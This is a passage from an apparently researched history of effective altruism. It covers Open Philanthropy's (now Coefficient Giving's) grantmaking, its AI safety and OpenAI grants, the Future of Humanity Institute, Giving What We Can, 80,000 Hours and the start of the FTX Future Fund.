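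Low spending on a problem can mislead, since donors may avoid it because it is hopeless. Tuna says her staff therefore look for a credible route to progress and people with the expertise to follow it. For lead exposure, they could check both against measurements of people's blood. The chance of an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster can't be measured this way, so staff rely on intermediate goals and their own comparisons between grants.

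### Bets that mostly fail

Open Philanthropy called its approach to uncertain projects "hits-based giving". A philanthropist, like a venture capitalist, can expect most projects to fail and hope that a few successes will make up for the losses. Open Philanthropy's staff often cite donors' funding of the research behind the birth control pill and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries, as giving that looked speculative at the time.

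A $1 million grant with a 5% chance of doing $100 million worth of good, and a 95% chance of doing nothing, has an expected value of $5 million, five times its cost. A funder who makes 20 such grants has a 36% chance of achieving nothing. With 100 grants, that chance falls below 1%. The method therefore suits a foundation with billions of dollars much better than a donor with a few thousand.

It is hard to tell whether a funder is good at this kind of giving. A funder that chooses projects poorly, so that each grant has only a 0.5% chance of success, loses half the value of each dollar on average. After 20 grants this funder will usually have no successes, but neither will more than a third of good funders. Any success therefore counts heavily in judging a funder, which gives the funder a reason to claim more credit for it than is due.

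### Dividing money between worldviews

The three criteria cannot settle disagreements about whose welfare counts. Suppose a dollar can either improve a year of life for 100 hens or give one person a fiftieth of a healthy year. If a hen's better year is worth a thousandth of a healthy human year, the hens gain five times as much as the person would, but if it is worth a hundred-thousandth, the person gains 20 times as much.

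A donor who thinks the two answers are equally likely, and goes by expected value alone, should give everything to the hen project. Its two possible values average about 0.05 healthy human years per dollar, against 0.02 for the health project. But that donor also thinks there is an even chance that the whole budget will achieve almost nothing.

Karnofsky's alternative, worldview diversification, was to give each plausible set of values a share of the money. One share goes to people alive today, another to animals, and another to preventing catastrophes that could affect many future generations. Within each share, staff try to allocate money so that the last dollar spent on each project does about the same amount of good. Returns usually fall as a field receives more money, so dividing the budget also avoids spending more on a cause that has run out of good projects.

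The drawback is that the division depends on judgment. Someone sure that future generations matter most will think Open Philanthropy wasted money on malaria nets, while someone sure that they don't will object to its AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving still divides its money this way, and Berger writes of difficult choices between worldviews when budgets are tight.

### How much money, and for what

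According to Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews*, Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, by far its highest total up to then, and a little over $650 million in 2024. Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the total jumped after 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | over $650 million | over $1 billion |
| From donors other than Good Ventures | over $100 million | over $200 million |
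| Technical research on AI safety | $46 million | $157 million |

Technical AI safety accounted for about a third of the increase. The staff had decided early in 2025 that the field now had plenty of useful experiments to run and mainly lacked money and people. They asked researchers for proposals, simplified their approval process and made more than 200 grants.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) breaks down 2025 grants by cause, using a public website that lists funders' grants. Of about $840 million, nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly for AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. The remaining $200 million or so went to other causes, such as farm animals.

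The $840 million is well short of the $1 billion that Berger reports. The website, introduced in *EA Grants Database* in February 2026, relies on what funders publish. Coefficient Giving usually publishes a grant within a few months, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it. In rare cases it keeps a grant private because publicity could endanger the recipient or the work. A commenter on the EA Forum analysis *Historical EA funding data* warned that Open Philanthropy's own database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

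If half the grants had still been missing from the database when *Jacobin* counted, the true figure for existential risk would be about $980 million. But Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. Together these would total almost $1.4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Berger's "over $1 billion". Coefficient Giving has therefore probably published most of the missing grants since the warning. By its own figures, at most about $600 million of the $1 billion, roughly 60%, went to catastrophic risks, so the gaps in the database affect the total much more than the proportions.

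In August 2026 Coefficient Giving said that the $1 billion it had set aside for GiveWell's recommendations that year was nearly double what it had given them in the previous decade. It had therefore given them a little over $500 million in that decade, about an eighth of the more than $4 billion it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give by late 2025.

The share of Coefficient Giving's grants that goes to catastrophic risks may now fall back. If it spent the whole $1 billion in one year and kept its other grants at the 2025 level, that share would be about a third. By 30 November 2026, however, it had made 30 grants on GiveWell's advice that year, worth $373.4 million, according to Reid. Berger also warned in March that AI grants might not grow much in 2026, because staff wanted to spend time helping to start organisations that could use far larger sums later.

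Tuna and Berger, who have the most say over the budget, both came late to AI. Tuna says her heart was in global health for most of her time as a donor. Berger, who used to run the global health grants, was at first sceptical that work on AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he expected progress in AI to slow down, and it did not. Tuna also cites this continued progress to explain her shift, along with her trust in the staff who had followed AI longest.

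### Hens, homes and proteins

In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, a couple of years out of law school, to run its farm-animal grants, and wrote publicly that he might not have enough experience. Early the next year it gave $2.5 million to three American groups campaigning for companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It also paid for standards that companies could adopt. Open Philanthropy's *Global Animal Partnership General Support 2016* describes a $500,000 grant to a certification scheme, made in the hope that campaigners could then press companies to sign up. Later grants took the campaigns abroad, including $3.3 million to Sinergia Animal for work in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to Open Philanthropy.

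Coefficient Giving says its grants have improved the lives of over three billion farm animals, mostly through promises by companies, and projects another ten billion over ten years if the reforms last. These numbers are large partly because the animals live short lives. If a farm replaces its laying hens every 18 months, a shed with room for 100,000 will house about 667,000 over ten years. A hen whose life has improved may still live in a crowded barn.

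Campaigners who started earlier deserve part of the credit. McDonald's promised in September 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada, before Bollard had made a grant, so the campaigners already had a method that worked. Open Philanthropy's money let them use it against many more companies in many more countries. Few other large donors cared about chickens, so someone else would probably not have paid for this work. Of Open Philanthropy's grants outside global health, these have the strongest claim to credit.

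The case of housing is less clear. Strict zoning rules stop developers from building homes in many expensive American cities. By the early 2010s many academics thought this pushed up rents, but hardly anyone campaigned on it. Berger made small grants to the California Renters Legal Advocacy and Education Fund, to California YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") and to the YIMBY movement's first conference. These were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. In 2025 Open Philanthropy started a $120 million fund with other donors to promote housing, science and economic growth.

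Coefficient Giving says groups it funded led the campaigns for two housing laws. New York City relaxed its zoning in December 2024 through its City of Yes plan, and California passed SB 79 in 2025, which allows apartment blocks near busy public transport stops. Coefficient Giving says the two will enable hundreds of thousands of homes. The city estimates 82,000 over 15 years from City of Yes, so most of the total would have to come from California. Both figures are for homes that developers may build if interest rates, land prices and construction costs allow.

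Politicians voted for these laws because rents were high and voters were angry, and technology companies also funded the campaigns. Stripe gave California YIMBY $1 million in 2018. The early grants probably gave legislators an organised group on their side sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

Open Philanthropy gave $11.3 million in 2018 to the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, where David Baker's laboratory designs proteins that do not exist in nature. Part of the money was for a flu vaccine that would protect against many strains. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, and Tuna calls the support an extraordinary success. But the Nobel committee singled out his team's design of the first such protein, in 2003, 15 years before the grant, so the money helped a leading scientist work faster. Most of the medical benefit is still to come, as Tuna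 implies when she speaks of "new possibilities" for vaccines against flu, syphilis and hepatitis C. She adds that some of the other science grants stalled or produced nothing useful.

Berger is more careful about claiming credit for the R21 malaria vaccine, which health services are now giving to children in Africa. Open Philanthropy paid for some of its late-stage trials, but in a footnote to his letter he says that Katharine Collins, who helped invent the vaccine as a graduate student and later joined his staff, deserves much more of the credit than the funding does.

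### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. OpenAI's founders had already announced pledges of $1 billion. Open Philanthropy said the case for its grant depended on a partnership, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

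Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI, the grant recipient. He shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Disclosing this conflict of interest let readers discount his judgment, but he remained in charge of Open Philanthropy and in line for a seat on OpenAI's board.

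Open Philanthropy's $30 million mattered more to OpenAI than the headline pledges suggest. OpenAI later said that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of all the donations. Once OpenAI had created a company that could take investment and Microsoft had put in $1 billion in 2019, the $30 million no longer gave Open Philanthropy much influence.

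Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then both Amodeis had left OpenAI to found a rival, Anthropic, with several colleagues who thought they could develop AI more safely. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days, and Toner lost her seat as a result.

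There is little evidence that the grant to OpenAI achieved its aims. The directors' power to restrain the company proved weak when they used it, and their earlier discussions are private, so outsiders cannot tell what Karnofsky changed while he was on the board. Some critics also blame the grant for helping to start the race to build advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy can't take credit for its good intentions without accepting a similar share of the blame. The grant did provide a fifth of OpenAI's early donations, but the company's later growth came from investors who would probably have found a talented laboratory anyway.

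It also spent much smaller sums on training people to work on AI safety. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that Stanford students were running in their spare time. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first cohort and today takes around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its former participants work full time on AI safety and security. Since it accepts only 4–7% of applicants, some would surely have found such jobs without it. Berger discloses that his wife began working there in December 2025.

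### Grants to the rationalists

Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) grew quickly after a cautious $500,000 grant in 2016. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years. It gave further money in 2019, and in 2020 it granted $7.7 million over two years, a small part of which came from another donor. The total was about $14 million. By 2019 a committee Open Philanthropy had set up for grants to effective altruist organisations was deciding the amounts.

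The 2020 grant worked out to about half of what MIRI spent that year. MIRI's leaders admitted before the end of the year that their private research had failed. A funder that expects most of its bets to fail can accept this, but Open Philanthropy had made its biggest bet on research it could not show to outsiders.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Applied Rationality just over $1 million in 2016 and another $1 million in 2018, as well as money for summer programmes for gifted students. It valued the Center as a source of recruits for work on global catastrophes. It also supported the team that rebuilt LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey suggested that LessWrong had been better value for money than the Center.

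These grants were small compared with the billions that Open Philanthropy directed in total, but they were large for the recipients. They also came from a single source, which left the organisations vulnerable to two people changing their minds.

### Good Ventures pulls out

That change came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas and would not expand into new causes for the time being. Together, those areas made up less than 5% of its annual grants (less than about $35 million at the previous year's level of spending). Berger shared the news on the EA Forum and apologised to the recipients for the unwelcome surprise and for not having seen it coming.

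Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas, but recipients and their friends pieced one together. It included building up the rationalist community, the welfare of wild animals and insects, and the possible welfare of digital minds. Lightcone Infrastructure lost Good Ventures' support, although LessWrong had done well in the 2020 survey.

Moskovitz gave his reasons in comments on Berger's post. He said the limit was not money but the attention, energy and political capital that each cause used up and the stress it caused, because people held him and Tuna responsible for whatever their grantees said or did. He declined to explain individual decisions because he expected critics to use anything he said in further attacks.

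Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was the most persistent objector. He argued that when a donor drops projects because they are embarrassing, everyone else who depends on it learns to avoid saying embarrassing things. Without a published list of what is forbidden, they must guess, and may avoid more than they need to. This is a serious problem in a field where one foundation supplies most of the money, and worse for people whose job is to raise unpopular possibilities. Open Philanthropy had itself chosen to fund AI safety when most people thought the subject was strange.

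The reply is that the fortune belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz, who never promised to pay for everything with a high expected value. They may also be right about the risks, since a scandal at one small grantee could make governments less willing to listen to a large one, and that harm could exceed the good the small one did. Neither side put numbers on this. The episode showed that the three criteria did not decide these cases, and that the donors' willingness to be associated with a project was in effect a fourth criterion.

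A member of Open Philanthropy's staff later complained of misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists about what the organisation funded and why. It turned down most proposals, for many reasons, so people couldn't infer the reason from a rejection. That is generally fair, but it doesn't apply to recipients who lost funding because of a new policy.

The break was not complete, as Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, more than Open Philanthropy had ever given it at one time. The freeze on new causes ended in 2025, when Open Philanthropy started its fund for housing and science and another for economic growth in poorer countries.

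### A new name and more donors

Open Philanthropy began to consider a new name in February 2025. Many people thought its staff worked for Good Ventures, as in practice they had for most of its history, and others confused it with better-known organisations. A naming agency proposed Coefficient Giving. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it, and the staff liked the idea that their research would multiply the effect of a donor's money.

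They also thought that "Open" no longer suited them. Publishing notes on every conversation had become too much work as the organisation grew. From 2012 to mid-2025 it wrote a short page about most grants. It has since moved to brief database entries, with a separate database for each cause instead of one for everything. Outsiders can still see where most of the money went, but it is harder for them to find out why the grants were made.

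Each of Coefficient Giving's programmes became a fund that other donors can join. It invites anyone who plans to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and offers a choice between these funds and a personal list of recommended grants. Its *Custom grant portfolios* describes a private donor who picks individual grants in AI safety and farm animal welfare, and the Skip Foundation, which commissioned a study of fighting dengue fever with mosquitoes that carry Wolbachia bacteria. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving and two other donors launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which health programmes to keep as foreign aid falls.

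Good Ventures still provided about four-fifths of the money in 2025, and outside donors supplied the rest. The new fund structure has so far only slightly reduced Coefficient Giving's dependence on one couple. Good Ventures' spending is rising. It has promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 as part of a plan to give faster, which Coefficient Giving describes as a temporary surge.

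The surge is partly meant to prepare for gifts that Coefficient Giving expects from newly rich people, many of them from AI companies. *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) invites applications to start new grantmaking funds for global health and wellbeing. Each fund would receive between $200,000 and $50 million or more, and Coefficient Giving will judge applications partly by whether the fund could attract and spend over $100 million from other donors.

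Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes the laboratory Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and ties the next wave of AI safety funding to the stock market listings of two AI companies. If their shares do well, their employees and early investors will have far more to give, but charities that have expanded in expectation of that money will be in trouble if the shares fall. Researchers who study whether AI companies are safe would also depend on donations that rise and fall with those companies' value.

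### Shares for malaria nets

Coefficient Giving has tried to deal with a narrower version of this conflict. It sometimes buys shares in companies working on AI safety or pandemic defence instead of making grants. If one of these companies prospered, Coefficient Giving would own part of a business affected by AI policy while also funding research on that policy.

The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced on 26 October that Coefficient Giving will normally give any shares it receives from these investments directly to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds. If Coefficient Giving invested $5 million for a 5% stake in a start-up that later sold for $1 billion, the foundation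 would receive $50 million, and Coefficient Giving would have no financial reason to prefer rules that raised the sale price.

The arrangement has limits. The words "by default" allow exceptions, and the pledge does not cover shares that Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, bought for himself. Staff who admire the charity might still be pleased to see its shares rise, though this is a much weaker temptation than owning them.

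The gift is welcome but hard for the charity to plan around. The charity warned supporters that the shares would not turn into cash for some time and that it needed donations as much as before. It had just estimated that it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years. Most start-ups fail, so the shares may be worth very little, though those in a single company may be worth more than all the nets the charity has bought.

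## The Oxford organisations

Philosophers at the University of Oxford started four organisations between 2005 and 2011 that shaped effective altruism. The Future of Humanity Institute studied humanity's long-term prospects until the university closed it in 2024. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the wider movement. Open Philanthropy funded all four after they were founded.

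Much of their thinking came from two older philosophers. Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child concerns people who are alive and poor now. Derek Parfit, who taught at Oxford, asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is the largest. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. He also knew some of the younger philosophers well. According to Ough, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were both lodging in Parfit's house when Sandberg came to work for Bostrom's new institute in January 2006.

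### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur with an interest in the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute for three years. From then until 2016, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, about 60% of the institute's money came from the Oxford school that Martin had funded, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors.

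In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. Their first big project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, had European Union funding. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and five books, though Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done more to satisfy the grants than to further the institute's purpose.

Bostrom and Sandberg had been on the extropian mailing list with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 1990s. The blog Overcoming Bias opened under the institute's name in 2006, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's conference on global catastrophes in 2008. He and Bostrom later wrote a chapter together on the ethics of AI. But the institute opened a year before the blog, with Martin's money and university backing. Of the four kinds of tie, "joined later" fits it best, although its staff helped to start the community.

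The researchers liked questions that other academics avoided. In one paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", by which a group of well-meaning people can do something that nearly all of them think unwise. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so at least one will probably publish. The paper recommended that people in this position defer to the group or, preferably, build institutions that decide for everyone.

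Another paper used the length of time humans have survived to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural disasters. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million. The true risk must be much lower, so if extinction is a serious danger this century, most of the danger comes from human activity. One objection is that an extinct species could not do this calculation, so any species that does it will find that it has survived, however high the risk was. The institute's researchers spent years studying this bias and how to correct for it.

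Their best-known work began in 2009 as a chapter about AI in a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk. The chapter kept growing, and in 2014 he published it as *Superintelligence*, which helped to change Holden Karnofsky's mind. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and its staff grew to about 40.

The institute's influence is clearest in what its people did next. Jan Leike, who had spent time there, helped create the method AI companies now use to train language models on human feedback. Its AI policy team left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), reached the British prime minister, who quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations. Sandberg, who worked at the institute, admits that people elsewhere did much of the work to build these fields.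 Some of the researchers would probably have gone into AI anyway, but few other universities were paying anyone to study its dangers in 2011, when the institute hired its first specialist.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which in 2020 stopped it from hiring and raising money. Much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, a researcher there, heard the news from a university technician who wanted his computer back.

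Former staff blame the faculty's bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept.

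The university told Bostrom that it did not have the capacity to manage the institute, but gave no public reason for closing it. In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it described the decision as difficult and thanked the researchers.

The institute had made itself hard to manage. A former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that it constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Staff once bought a SIM card for a guest and never cancelled it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bills. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its training programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits that the institute neglected those relations. Oxford's rules alone cannot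 explain the closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional way, was still open in the same faculty when Bostrom's institute closed.

Some critics connect the institute's closure with an email Bostrom sent to the extropian list in 1996, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published it in January 2023, with an apology, after learning that the philosopher Émile Torres had found it. The university suspended him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. It also denied that the email had led to the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email can't have started the dispute. But the suspension kept Bostrom away for months while his staff were looking for a way to save the institute, in another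 part of the university or outside it.

### Ord's sum and the 10% pledge

Toby Ord was already working with Bostrom in 2006, when they published a paper on people's bias towards the status quo. Giving What We Can grew out of Ord's arguments about ethics as an undergraduate, when friends often asked why he didn't just give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his position was absurd, but according to the EA Forum, he wrote in 2007 that he had come to find the suggestion "increasingly sensible".

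He expected each cure by the Fred Hollows Foundation, an eye charity, to cost £24, so his planned 42,000 cures would cost about £1 million. He could afford that over a career if he lived on roughly £20,000 a year and gave away the rest.

Few people would live like that, so the pledge is to give a tenth of one's income. Someone who earns £30,000 a year would give £3,000 a year, or £120,000 over 40 years, which would pay for 5,000 cures at Ord's price per cure. That is about an eighth of what Ord planned, but it hardly changes the donor's life.

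The £24 price is the weakest part of the calculation. GiveWell's early estimates of the cost of saving a life were far too low, and this figure may be too low for similar reasons. But if a cure cost ten times as much, the same pledger would still pay for 500. Ord also argued that the choice of charity matters more than the size of the gift, because he found that some health programmes do more than 100 times as much good per pound as others. A person who gives a tenth of their income to a programme 100 times better than average does ten times as much good as someone with the same income who gives everything to an average one.

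Giving What We Can opened in November 2009 with 23 members and reached 300 in January 2013. By March 2022, according to the University of Oxford (2022), more than 7,000 people in 95 countries had taken the pledge. They had given over $250 million and promised $2.5 billion. The ten-thousandth person signed the pledge in August 2025, and Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) put donations by pledgers in 2024 at more than $50 million.

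Money given is a much better measure than money promised. Giving What We Can now expects the average pledger to donate about $100,000 before retiring. At that rate, 7,000 pledgers would give $700 million, less than a third of the $2.5 billion they had promised by 2022, though a few very rich members could raise the total.

### What pledgers would have given anyway

Some people who sign the pledge would have given the money without it. Giving What We Can therefore tries to count only the donations it caused, and divides them by its own costs to get what it calls its giving multiplier. A multiplier below 1 would mean that its funders could do more good by giving directly to the charities.

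Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated the share by asking pledgers what they would have done otherwise. He assumed that the organisation had influenced non-respondents half as much as respondents. The estimate was 37% for ordinary pledgers and 14% for those who record more than $1 million a year. Ordinary pledgers gave about 81% of the money, so the weighted average was 33%.

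On that figure, the pledge causes about $33,000 of an average pledger's $100,000. Whitfield then made deductions for gifts to less effective charities and for gifts far in the future, which may do less good than money given now. This left about $15,000. To avoid counting the same money twice, Giving What We Can advises that whoever persuades a person to sign should claim $10,000 of this, with the other $5,000 credited to the work of keeping them involved. Other organisations may still count the same money. If a pledger buys mosquito nets on GiveWell's advice, GiveWell may also count the gift as money it raised.

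The surveys are the weak point, because people can only guess what they would have done, and those who like an organisation may give it too much credit. When Whitfield used a sceptic's figure at every step, the multiplier fell from 6 to 0.9. He thinks it very unlikely that he was too optimistic about everything at once.

The multiplier had been 30 for 2020–2022. It fell partly because Whitfield used stricter methods, and partly because yearly costs rose about two and a half times while new pledges came in about 40% more slowly. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports a multiplier of 7 for 2025, with $16 million in extra donations at a cost of $2.3 million. This is an average, and the last dollars spent may achieve much less. If the first $1 million had brought in $12 million and the remaining $1.3 million only $4 million, the average would still be 7, but the later spending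 would have returned about $3 per dollar.

Many pledgers also stop giving, or at least stop recording their gifts. About 59% record a donation in their first year, and about 30% do after five years. Members do not have to report their gifts, but when Whitfield surveyed those who had recorded nothing, he found no clear sign that most of them were donating.

By 2026 Giving What We Can had about 11,500 pledgers. It gained 1,080 in 2025 and hoped for about 1,500 in 2026. Its strategy for 2026 was to concentrate on Britain and the United States and not to set up in new countries. Its long-term goal is a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year. If the number of new pledges grew by 40% every year, it would reach that goal in about 17 years.

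### 80,000 Hours and earning to give

William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in February 2011 under the name High Impact Careers. The present name refers to the rough number of hours in a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. They reasoned that if the choice of charity matters so much, the choice of job might matter more.

Their most famous suggestion was earning to give. Instead of taking a modestly paid job at a charity, a graduate might become a banker and donate enough to pay several people to do that work. Matt Wage, an early convert, studied philosophy with Singer at Princeton, took a job at a trading firm and gave away about half of what he earned.

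Critics object that well-paid jobs can do harm. The defence was that someone else would take the job anyway and probably give away less. Suppose a trader donates £50,000 a year and the job does £40,000 worth of harm. If a replacement would have done 90% of that harm, the trader's decision adds only £4,000 worth. The defence therefore depends on the 90% figure, which nobody can measure. Many people also believe they are responsible for harm they do, even if somebody else would otherwise have done it.

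A more practical objection is that people change. A graduate who takes a job in finance to give may give much less after ten years among rich colleagues. The drop in recorded donations among Giving What We Can's pledgers somewhat supports this worry.

80,000 Hours changed its advice for another reason. According to the EA Forum, leading organisations began recommending earning to give less often around 2015, because billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz had committed so much money that skilled people were harder to find than funds. Someone who donates $50,000 a year adds 0.005% to what a foundation spending $1 billion can do, while one more good researcher in a field of 100 people adds about 1%. The argument weakens whenever a large donor disappears, as happened in 2022 when Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried had been the best-known example of earning to give, and his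 fraud made the objection about harm much harder to dismiss.

Measuring the effect of career advice is harder than counting donations. For years 80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes", meaning people who told its staff that the advice had changed their intended career and that they expected to do more good as a result. It recorded more than 3,000. Staff later gave each change a weight, from 0.1 for a small one to 10 or more for the most valuable. One person at 10 counted for as much as 100 people at 0.1, so the total depended heavily on how staff judged a few cases. They later studied the most important cases one by one and estimated how much valuable work each had added.

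Any such estimate has to allow for what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a charity's best applicant would do £100,000 worth of good in a year and the runner-up £80,000. Hiring the best applicant adds £20,000, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. If there was an even chance that the best applicant would have applied without advice, the adviser's share of the £20,000 is £10,000. These numbers are not recorded anywhere, and the person who received the advice is often the only source for them. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which 80,000 Hours came between LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality on value for money, was a useful check because 80,000 Hours did not run it.

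80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well, which brought its advice closer to the rationalists' main concern. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, has been its chief executive since 2024. A graduate who cares most about poverty or animals now gets less from its advice than in 2011, and may do better with a newer charity such as Probably Good, which covers a wider range of causes.

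### The vote on a name

In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to pay staff, which meant registering a charity to cover both. They also had no good word for the people they were trying to recruit. The usual term, "super-hardcore do-gooder", was a joke. MacAskill describes this in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, a 2014 post that draws on old emails.

Members suggested words for three parts of the name: a kind of person, a quality and a kind of organisation. This produced a shortlist of 15 names, including Effective Utilitarian Community, Alliance for Rational Compassion and Big Visions Network. MacAskill wanted "effective altruism". Michelle Hutchinson, later one of the first employees, preferred "rational altruism", and people from Leverage Research, the American group that later organised the first EA Summit, preferred "strategic altruism". The Centre for Effective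 Altruism won clearly. MacAskill's post lists 17 voters and dates the vote to 5 December, while his later chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* gives 3 December.

The voters were naming a legal entity that they meant the public never to hear of, not a movement, and MacAskill thought the phrase "effective altruism" too abstract to catch on. It spread through 80,000 Hours' website, a Facebook group and a talk that Singer gave in 2013. Jeff Kaufman asked what to call the movement in *A Name for a Movement?* in March 2012, and in a February 2013 update he noted that people seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

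Rationalists had used the words earlier. In January 2003 a contributor called Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. Anand argued that giving $1,000 to an AIDS charity would do good, but that work towards the singularity would do far more. Yudkowsky wrote about how to be "an effective altruist" on Overcoming Bias in 2007. When a commenter on MacAskill's post complained that it ignored this, Yudkowsky replied that saying he had coined the term might give him too much credit.

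According to the same commenter, Ord read LessWrong, so he may have half-remembered the phrase. But the voters reached the name by combining lists of words, and neither Yudkowsky nor any of the Singularity Institute's leaders voted. Giving What We Can had also been collecting pledges for two years by then. Even if the name did echo an earlier phrase, that would not make the rationalists its founders.

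### Effective Ventures

The Centre registered as a charity in 2012 and was at first little more than a legal shell. In 2015 and 2016 it took over running Giving What We Can and the movement's main conference. In 2018 it rebuilt the EA Forum with LessWrong's software, and this shared software is one of the Centre's most concrete links to the rationalists.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also employed staff, held money and handled legal work for a growing number of other projects. In 2022 the part that did this took the name Effective Ventures, and the Centre became one of its many projects. Others included 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the magazine *Asterisk*. Each had its own leaders and donors, but legally they belonged to two charities, one British and one American.

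A new project could start work without waiting for its own registration, bank account or payroll, but all the projects shared the same legal risks. Effective Ventures had received money from FTX, which failed in November 2022, and eventually had to pay it back. A careers service and a magazine were exposed to the bankruptcy, whether or not they had dealt with Bankman-Fried themselves.

Effective Ventures decided to spin off its projects. In October 2023 it announced that Rob Gledhill, one of the 17 voters in 2011, would be the new chief executive of its British charity. Giving What We Can left the American charity in April 2024 and the British one in August. The move was expensive, and Whitfield names it as one reason the multiplier fell. It also improved Giving What We Can's records. The database it used inside the federation had missed gifts of shares and donations through payrolls, and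 Whitfield estimated that counting them would raise recorded donations from people who had not pledged by about 8%. 80,000 Hours became independent in 2025.

The Centre for Effective Altruism still runs the EA Forum and supports local groups and conferences. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, previously ran the American half of Effective Ventures. The Centre works to build the effective altruism community, whose size is difficult to measure. The researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that the community had 2,315 highly engaged members and between 4,700 and 10,000 in all. GiveWell, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours had also brought people in, and nobody has worked out how many would have joined without the Centre.

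## The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker that paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, FTX, went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been stealing from its customers. Effective altruism lost more money and trust in the collapse than in any other failure.

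### From a lunch to a trading firm

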